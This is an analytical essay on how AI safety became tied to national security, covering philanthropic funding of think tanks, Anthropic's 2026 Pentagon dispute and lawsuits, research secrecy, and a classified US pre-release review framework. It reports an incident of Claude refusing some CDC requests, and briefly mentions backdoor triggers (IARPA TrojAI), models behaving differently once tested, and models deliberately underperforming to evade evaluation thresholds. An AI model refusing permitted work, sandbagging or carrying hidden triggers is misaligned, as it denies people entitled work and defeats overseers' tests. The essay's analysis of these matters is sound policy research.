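Philanthropists worried about extinction provided much of the money that connected AI safety to national security. They funded think tanks, fellowships and surveys that brought the subject to security officials. Governments and military customers now spend heavily too, and they have sometimes chosen what researchers study. Cases where their money made safety researchers drop a question are harder to find. The best test of a company's dependence on a defence customer came in 2026, when Anthropic refused terms the Pentagon demanded and lost its military business.

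### Philanthropists and security think tanks

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommends grants funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to found CSET, the think tank that Matheny first directed. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University* describes CSET's purpose as nonpartisan analysis of new technologies and their security implications. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant for Open Philanthropy in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. He had earlier run MIRI, which directly linked the early existential risk researchers to the new security think tank.

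Open Philanthropy continued to support CSET. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021) records another $38.92 million over three years, awarded in August 2021 particularly for work on security and AI. An article on CSET's website gives $42 million. A smaller grant from earlier that year brought the total to about $102 million. CSET called Open Philanthropy its "main funder", which seems fair. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) lists the next grant on record, $275,000 for 12 months, compared with about $13 million a year from Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant.

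Open Philanthropy also gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy helped start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, previously worked at CSET.

Besides paying for the workshops and report at FAS, the Future of Life Institute funded a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank. IST released the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* in September 2026. Respondents to the 70 questions included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Some questions were close to the field's founding concerns, such as whether AI would irreversibly escape human control. The Future of Life Institute now has its own national security lead,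 Hamza Chaudhry, who said of the survey that it was time to treat AI "as a core national security priority".

With these grants, people from the AI safety field paid to get the attention of security institutions, and to some extent they succeeded. This differs from defence institutions buying their way into the field. Chaudhry's appeal is a securitizing move by an employee of an organisation that has worried about human extinction from the start. But the philanthropists could not control what officials would do with their new interest in AI. Several people from CSET, for example, went on to help design the 2022 chip controls, which a donor who wanted to prevent a race might have mixed feelings about.

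### The investigations of 2023

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Horizon fellows, whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy's grants, were working on AI policy for influential senators and in federal agencies. Critics told him the fellows could shift Congress's attention from harms AI was already causing to remote catastrophes. They also suspected the licensing rules favoured by some people in this network would protect the leading AI companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

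Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not select fellows for their belief in extreme risks and did not pursue a particular policy agenda. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows.

That December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including a requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. Some RAND employees were uneasy about the Open Philanthropy money and the influence of effective altruism. Matheny, by then RAND's president, told a staff meeting that the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security were themselves deeply concerned about catastrophic risks from AI and had asked for RAND's analysis. A RAND spokesman said the organisation had policies to prevent conflicts of interest.

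Both accounts could be true. Officials may well have asked for the work, and the grants ensured that RAND had people ready to do it. A funder can influence policy without instructing anyone, by helping to decide which experts are available when officials want advice. Bordelon's articles did not show that a fellow or analyst changed a conclusion to please Open Philanthropy, but they suggest one way that concern about loss of control could have reached Biden's order.

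### What governments spend

The amounts below are approximate and come from different years, but they show roughly how government budgets compare with philanthropic grants and defence contracts.

| Who pays | Who receives it | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (2021 grant) | CSET | $13 million |
| Hewlett Foundation (2024 grant) | CSET | $0.3 million |
| US government (2026) | CAISSI | $10 million |
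| British government (2025) | AISI | £66 million |
| US Defense Department (2025 agreement) | Anthropic | Up to $100 million |

One philanthropic funder gave a Washington think tank more each year than the American government now gives its own testing centre. The Defense Department's agreement is the largest item, but it was for AI products and services, so the share that could have supported safety research is unknown and probably small.

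American defence and intelligence agencies also commission research directly. DARPA began a programme on explainable AI in 2017 so that soldiers and analysts could understand why a system had made a recommendation. Two years later it began funding defences against manipulated inputs, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a road sign. IARPA's TrojAI programme looks for hidden triggers, which an attacker can plant by tampering with a model's training. The model then behaves normally until it receives the trigger, when it does something harmful. Safety researchers study a very similar problem when they ask whether a model might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

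Interpretability is probably the best place to look for an effect of this money. DARPA's programme began while interpretability was driving much of the field's growth. But researchers had many other reasons to study it. Hospitals and banks were starting to use neural networks whose decisions nobody could explain, and the European Union had adopted a data protection law that many people read as granting a right to an explanation. To separate these causes, somebody would have to compare the work of groups that DARPA funded with that of similar groups it did not fund.

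### Ways that money could influence research

The most direct way for funders to steer research is to choose the topic. CAISSI did this when it asked Scale AI for a benchmark on chemistry. Philanthropists do it too. Open Philanthropy directed its 2021 grant towards security and AI, and the Future of Life Institute paid for a survey of retired officers about AI catastrophes. A funder's choice of topic is therefore not a sign of securitization by itself. It also depends on why the funder chose the topic and what the researchers would have done with other money.

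Security clearances could have a larger effect over time, because they determine who can do the work. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before the company obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. Few university groups or small non-profits could manage that. Only citizens can normally get American clearances, and many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. If more safety research requires classified information, large companies and American staff will have an advantage unrelated to the quality of their ideas. This seems likely to matter, though there are no good figures on whether it has already changed who works in the field.

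Funding can also bring access to officials, which researchers may value more than the money. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the few people who can order a model tested or delayed. Researchers might therefore emphasise biological weapons and China in their reports, even if nobody has asked them to. The CNAS and FAS security primers are consistent with this, but both organisations already specialised in security. Officials need the researchers too. In IST's survey, some respondents complained that policymakers rely on industry for technical expertise.

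Dependence on a customer could also steer research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all employ many safety researchers, and in mid-2025 the Defense Department gave each of them, along with xAI, an agreement worth up to $200 million. A company that wants such an agreement renewed might avoid research or public statements that the department dislikes, and outsiders usually wouldn't find out. Anthropic's dispute with the department is useful because it put both sides' emails and draft contracts into court records.

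### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

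In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's AI contracts. According to *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026), Hegseth's memo also told the military to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not fixed by statute. The memo shows how a race with a rival can become a reason to tolerate the problem that AI safety researchers are trying to solve.

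Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department of War that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human supervision. He was also worried about surveillance that is already legal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he explained that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. No analyst could read them all, but a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

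The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose American systems to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

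President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. On 4 March the department confirmed the designation in a letter. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the letter was much narrower than the announcement and affected customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

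### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: in Anthropic's favour | 25 September: in the department's favour, 2–1 |
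| Latest position | The government's appeal against the March ruling was still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Department of War had first argued that the company might sabotage Claude through a back door. It later conceded that Anthropic had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, which left only the claim that it could not trust the company. Lin did not believe officials feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating a contract after the ban and were still discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, her final ruling set aside one designation, the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, and the steps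 agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order.

The judges in Washington deferred more to the department. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them explaining in April that they did not want to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In September, the majority decided that the designation was reasonable and not retaliatory, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly restricted models might shut down without notice and cause important operations to fail. The department could point to one real incident, in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although that agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic soon corrected the problem.

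The department's best argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that an elected government is responsible for its wars, and its commanders can reasonably want equipment whose manufacturer cannot decide which lawful orders it will follow. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Anthropic had said the same and offered to help with the change. The court dispute was over whether the government could go much further than cancelling a contract.

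The Washington ruling currently keeps Anthropic out of the department's contracts, while the California ruling protects most of its other business. On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full appeals court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

In securitization theory, Hegseth's designation counts as an exceptional measure, because no American company had received it before and he justified it by national security. One of the two courts that could have stopped him accepted that justification, and the other rejected it. He was also responding to a safety restriction, so the department was treating a company's caution about AI as the threat.

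### Who depended on whom

Anthropic's refusal is fairly strong evidence that a defence contract does not automatically make a company obedient. But Anthropic had other customers, and the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic says the wider punishment, the designation, has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A think tank that gets nearly all its money from one source would find it much harder to refuse.

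Anthropic had also accepted most of what the department wanted before refusing to drop the last two restrictions. Amodei's public statement began with the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He may simply believe in this cause, since a company that gives up that much money to oppose China does not seem to have adopted the national security framing just to win a contract.

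Amodei offered to work with the department on making autonomous weapons more reliable, but the department did not accept. If it had, a defence customer would have gained a role in Anthropic's research agenda at the company's own suggestion.

The military had also come to depend on Anthropic. Singh cites a Washington Post report that Claude was still proposing targets in the war with Iran during the ban, and that the administration would have forced the company to keep supplying Claude if necessary. The department needed about half a year to find replacements. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it expected to move the rest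 by October.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. If a competitor takes the work that one company refuses, the customer can get what it wants without changing anyone's mind. But Sam Altman soon admitted that the deal had been rushed. He amended its terms after public criticism, including an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Some employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so a company may have to worry about them at least as much as about a defence customer.

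Members of the security establishment also supported Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for the company, and IST filed one with Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director. Saif Khan, formerly of CSET and the National Security Council, joined another. Philanthropists had funded IST and CSET, but their money probably doesn't explain these briefs, since trade associations, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians also supported Anthropic.

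## Has the research become more secret?

Much AI research is more secret than it was in 2017, but most of the change began before intelligence agencies had any influence over it. Researchers withheld work they considered dangerous, and companies stopped describing how they built their models. Large-scale state secrecy began only in June 2026. Since then the US government has classified its tests of how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, reportedly told its testing centre to stop publishing reports on what models can do, and refused to release its rules for reviewing new models.

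### Information hazards

Existential risk researchers worried about dangerous knowledge long before most of them had any contact with defence institutions. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper that sorted harmful but true information into types, but he did not propose a rule about what to suppress. The blueprint of a nuclear weapon is a data hazard, because a bomb-maker lacks the details. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when an expert points out which of many public facts is dangerous, saving an attacker a long search.

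People who feared losing control of AI thought that publishing research could be dangerous even if every reader meant well. An engineer at another company might use a paper on machine reasoning to build a powerful system sooner, before anyone knew how to control it.

OpenAI started in 2015 with a promise to share its work widely. In its April 2018 charter, it still committed to publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It planned to share more research on safety, policy and standards instead. The charter appeared two months after the report on malicious uses of AI suggested exploring alternatives to full openness.

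MIRI went much further in November 2018, when its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most new results to itself unless somebody made a specific case for releasing them. He worried that work on the foundations of AI might speed up the technology. He also wanted researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they were safe to publish, and to spend less time explaining themselves to outsiders.

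Two years later MIRI reported that this line of research had made less progress than it had hoped, and its leaders began looking for other approaches. Outsiders had not seen the work, so they could not tell whether secrecy had contributed to the lack of progress. By 2024 the institute had made communication with the public and policymakers its priority.

MIRI's policy shows that a research group can adopt strict secrecy without a government, a rival state or a security clearance. The policy fits the Copenhagen School's theory fairly well, since MIRI's leaders described a threat to humanity's survival, their staff accepted the claim, and the institute gave up the ordinary scientific practice of publishing. One could call this macrosecuritization within a single institute, although MIRI bound only itself and could reverse the policy at any time.

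### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known test of these norms began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. Some academics complained that nobody could check OpenAI's results, and that the company was getting publicity by calling its product dangerous.

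OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, while outside partners studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model. They estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. Withholding the model had therefore delayed public access to such a model by at most about six months. OpenAI released its full version on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

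That result does not show whether the caution was needed. The delay may have helped a little, or GPT-2 may have written too badly to be much use to criminals.

Some of the feared harms did arrive later, with much better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its products, though none seemed to have gained many more readers by using them. The evidence is clearer for phishing. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on about 100 volunteers in 2024. The click rate was 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, the same as for emails by human experts, and 12% for ordinary spam. OpenAI was right about what language models might do, but too early in thinking that this model could do it.

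### When publication helps attackers

Many people in computer security believe that publishing a flaw makes everyone safer, because it prompts the people responsible to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether this also holds for AI research. They compared how much a publication helps people who want to misuse the knowledge with how much it helps people who want to prevent misuse. Attackers gain little if they would soon have found the information anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if a good remedy exists and they can distribute it quickly.

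Whether publishing a software flaw leads to fewer attacks than keeping it secret depends on how quickly the maintainers repair it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program that will go out of use in 50 weeks. If the researcher keeps quiet, a few attackers discover the flaw on their own and carry out 2 successful attacks a week, or 100 in all. If the researcher publishes, many more attackers learn of it and carry out 20 a week, but only until the maintainers repair the program.

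| Time to repair | Attacks if the researcher publishes | Attacks if the researcher keeps quiet | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 40 | 100 | Publish |
| 5 weeks | 100 | 100 | No difference |
| 10 weeks | 200 | 100 | Keep quiet |

The researcher can do better than either by warning only the maintainers. If the repair takes 10 weeks, attackers then manage only 20 attacks. So security researchers usually give maintainers a head start, often 90 days, before they publish.

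The answer also depends on how easily attackers can find the flaw if it isn't published. If AI models raise the number of attacks in that case from 2 to 8 a week, keeping the flaw secret leads to 400 attacks, and publishing is safer whenever the repair takes less than 20 weeks. As capable models spread, secrecy protects people less.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned researchers not to assume that openness favours defenders in AI. Nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice on the telephone the way a maintainer patches a program. Banks and families can adopt new habits, but this may take years. The same reasoning does not justify keeping everything secret. A method for detecting deception in a model may help every developer and give attackers very little, so a sensible policy would treat it differently from a working cyberattack.

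### What companies keep to themselves

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 without stating the model's size or how it was trained. The company cited both competition and safety, and an outsider cannot tell how much each one mattered. Other leading companies also began to publish less about their methods. Stanford researchers who score AI developers on disclosure reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although they had changed some of their criteria in between.

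Companies also guard the weights of their best models. Most discussion of how to protect them goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report from May 2024. Sella Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. They also defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop an amateur, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought companies could not yet reach the highest level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

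A company can keep a model's weights secret and still publish what it learns from them, so weight security doesn't have to make research findings secret. But it affects who can do the research. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, so researchers outside the companies usually work on models whose developers have released them. Research on the most capable systems is therefore concentrated among people with access through a company or a government institute.

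### Classified tests and the role of the NSA

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide who sees them.

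The NSA helps build the tests and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models have crossed it. The director has to consult several other officials, but under the order none of them can overrule the decision.

A developer can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model before the public does. The order also created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. It is meant to give maintainers private warnings on a national scale.

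The tests are secret but formally voluntary. Trump's order explicitly does not authorize any licence or permit for releasing a model. According to PBS News, the White House said that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that doing so would harm free speech and innovation.

The government soon showed that it had other ways to control a release. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a filing in the lawsuit over the framework, says officials had never used export-control powers for such a purpose. Officials let Mythos 5 return first to an undisclosed set of trusted partners, and lifted the controls entirely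 on 30 June. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted, and OpenAI agreed without a public order.

Participation is still voluntary, but a company that had watched this happen might reasonably hesitate to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

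### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after the order, newspapers reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the story to the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited several people familiar with the matter. No public document gives the instruction or the reason for it. But in November ABC News also said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. By then, the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

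This secrecy is more worrying than classifying a new test because it took away information that was already available. Researchers could use CAISI's reports to compare a company's claims about a model with the results of a government test. Companies still publish their own evaluations, but they have an interest in favorable results.

The halt seems to have been incomplete, since CAISI and its British counterpart released their unflattering assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. It would be a strong sign of national securitization if officials allowed reports that reflect badly on a rival but held back reports on American models. But one joint assessment is too little to establish that pattern, and the British institute may have wanted to publish it anyway.

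### The framework that nobody could read

The rules for the 30-day review were due by 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had finished them on time but would not publish them. The executive order had classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers had expected to see details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that leaving things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

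Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with these and other large companies, including Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to the arrangement. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. As Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, and Protect Democracy describe it:

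- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release.
- They should hold the model in a high-security environment and log all access to it during the review.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.
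- Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are left out.

During the review, a company would also have to limit its own employees' access to the model. This could be a useful precaution, because companies sometimes use powerful models internally long before anyone outside knows about them. It might also hinder safety research, because if the limit applies to a company's alignment and interpretability teams, they would lose up to a month with the model just before its release. Reading the text would presumably settle whether it does.

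### The freedom-of-information suit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE. It made the requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than the usual 20 days because it was short of staff. The other bodies had given no substantive response by the end of August, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

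A court case usually takes much longer than a 30-day review. Protect Democracy argued for a quick decision because new models were already going through the process, which meant the public would learn the rules only after officials had applied them.

The first documents arrived within two weeks, but officials had blacked out nearly all of the 132 pages (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Marcus learned little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

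Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government nevertheless declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October the cyber director's office said it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter:

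| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access | 46 | National security, the same law, and companies' confidential information |

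The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. In early August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the framework afterwards, which the rules have long allowed even after someone has requested a document. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". By early November no court seemed to have ruled on that claim.

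A government can have good reasons to hide how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, but it is much harder to see how an enemy could exploit knowing which statute the government is acting under. The exemption for confidential advice, which exists so that officials can speak frankly to their lawyers, may well cover the draft, but it does not prevent the White House from stating which law it relies on.

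### How strong is the case for secrecy?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. If a hostile government knew which tasks the NSA used, it could infer which kinds of attack American agencies look for and which they might miss. A developer could also train a model to score just below a known threshold, or train it on leaked questions until the score meant nothing. Even Hickok (2026), one of the order's sharper critics, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classification keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A similar argument could apply to the trusted partners' names, since thieves would like to know which companies hold a powerful model before its release.

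Some people in the AI safety field welcomed the order. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that grew out of an effective altruist research group, praised it for building institutions that could respond to an AI emergency. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, one of the institute's experts considered classified benchmarks an important step towards managing the risks systematically. The same expert wanted the government to look beyond cyberattacks, for instance at models that can automate AI research, and to include models that a company uses internally and never releases. From this point of view, a partly secret review is much better than none. Existential risk researchers had been asking for years for the government to test models before their release.

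An IAPS researcher pointed out that the order gives independent evaluators no apparent role, and doubted that government staff could keep up with the number of new models. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but worried that it is vague about how the NSA chooses models.

The lack of an outside check matters because AI tests are easy to get wrong, especially when a model deliberately does badly. When evaluators publish their methods, other researchers can find such mistakes. If the NSA has set its threshold too high, a dangerous model will pass, and the only people able to notice may be those who chose the number. The secrecy also limits defenders. Hickok notes that many cybersecurity professionals at critical infrastructure companies will not know the threshold.

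Protecting the tests also does not require secrecy about everything else. Scale AI keeps DualChem's questions private but has published the range of scores. The NSA could similarly publish a model's general level of ability and the kinds of tasks it was tested on. Regulators of medicines and cars protect companies' trade secrets while publishing the standards that products must meet.

Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than keeping the tests secret, because the framework mainly concerns procedure. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for national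 security, but they wanted to know the standards, the requirements and how the process works, partly because Congress was writing its own frontier AI legislation.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favours large companies. It says the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan its release around them, while a competitor has to guess. Leaving open-weight models out of the framework could help their developers by sparing them a delay, or hurt them if customers come to prefer models that seem to have government approval. It also means the review does not cover the Chinese open models that most worry officials in Washington.

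Critics also doubt that this administration will fairly use a process the public cannot see. Joe Allen (2026) makes this argument for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, citing the government's retaliation against AI companies that limited how their technology could be used. A federal judge in California had reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's treatment a few days before the suit. The argument for published rules does not depend on who is president, because a later administration will inherit the same powers. Someone who trusts this administration might reply that rules written for emergencies need some flexibility.

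Secrecy also makes it hard for researchers to judge whether the government is managing a risk or fighting an enemy. One sign of risk management is that restrictions ease once safeguards work. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Officials might have found a danger and then seen it fixed, or they might equally have given in to commercial pressure. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the threshold or the test results.

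### A possible repair

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the NSA's work without declassifying it. The Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are non-profits that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would examine.

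Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use. The extra step would take time and money, but the federation considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. Time may be the bigger difficulty. IAPS notes that evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods companies allow, and the assessors would have to fit their work into the same 30 days.

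The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or an electricity company could then find out whether it qualifies and object if officials turned it down unfairly. The government could do this without naming the partners or revealing anything about its tests.

These changes would make errors in the classified tests more likely to be discovered, at least within the government, but they would do less for the public. The assessors would be independent of AI companies but would rely for much of their funding on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and their reports would presumably be secret too. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would go further by putting oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, thinks oversight belongs where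 people can see and question it.

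## Which risks are treated as exceptional, and which drop out?

Companies and governments reserve special measures mainly for AI that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They apply them less consistently to loss of control. Bias, job losses and concentration of power get ordinary regulation or none, and most AI rules don't cover military use. Security thinking explains part of this ranking, but some documents that name no enemy rank much the same risks highest.

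### What triggers special measures

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and set a threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add protections, such as filters that block questions about weapons, before releasing it. Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks for each of their most powerful models.

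Companies often revise their frameworks. The table uses the late 2025 versions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and American and British official texts up to 2026.

| Risk | Company frameworks | EU code | US government | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Thresholds at all three (at OpenAI, only for biological and chemical weapons) | Must assess | A testing priority since 2023 | Studies it |
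| Cyberattacks | Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Must assess | Classified threshold since 2026 | Studies it |
| Loss of control | Partly, through thresholds for AI that automates AI research | Must assess | Reporting duty from 2023 to 2025; now a research priority | Studies it |
| Manipulation | Threshold at Google DeepMind only | Must assess | Concern about foreign influence | Studies it |
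| Bias | No threshold | Should consider | Tests ordered in 2024, no longer required | Excluded since 2025 |
| Job losses | No threshold | No specific duty | Ordinary policy | No separate programme |
| Concentration of power | No threshold | Should consider | No special measure | No separate programme |
| Military use | No threshold | Outside the AI Act if the use is purely military | Encouraged, under the Pentagon's own rules | No separate programme |

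The British column shows only what AISI studies, since it cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

A risk that isn't treated as an emergency can still get attention. The AI Act has separate rules for systems that help employers choose whom to hire, so the EU deals with some kinds of bias through ordinary law. Wæver and his colleagues would probably have approved of this approach. Britain has no comparable AI law, which is one reason critics objected when its institute gave up work on bias.

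### Why a weapon fits the security frame and bias does not

OpenAI's April 2025 framework explains its choice of risks unusually clearly. The company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An engineered pandemic meets these criteria. Mass unemployment could cost as much, but it would develop over years, and governments could respond in that time.

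None of these criteria mentions an enemy or a nation, and the EU code also lists CBRN weapons and cyberattacks among its four main risks without naming a rival. The ranking alone is therefore poor evidence of securitization.

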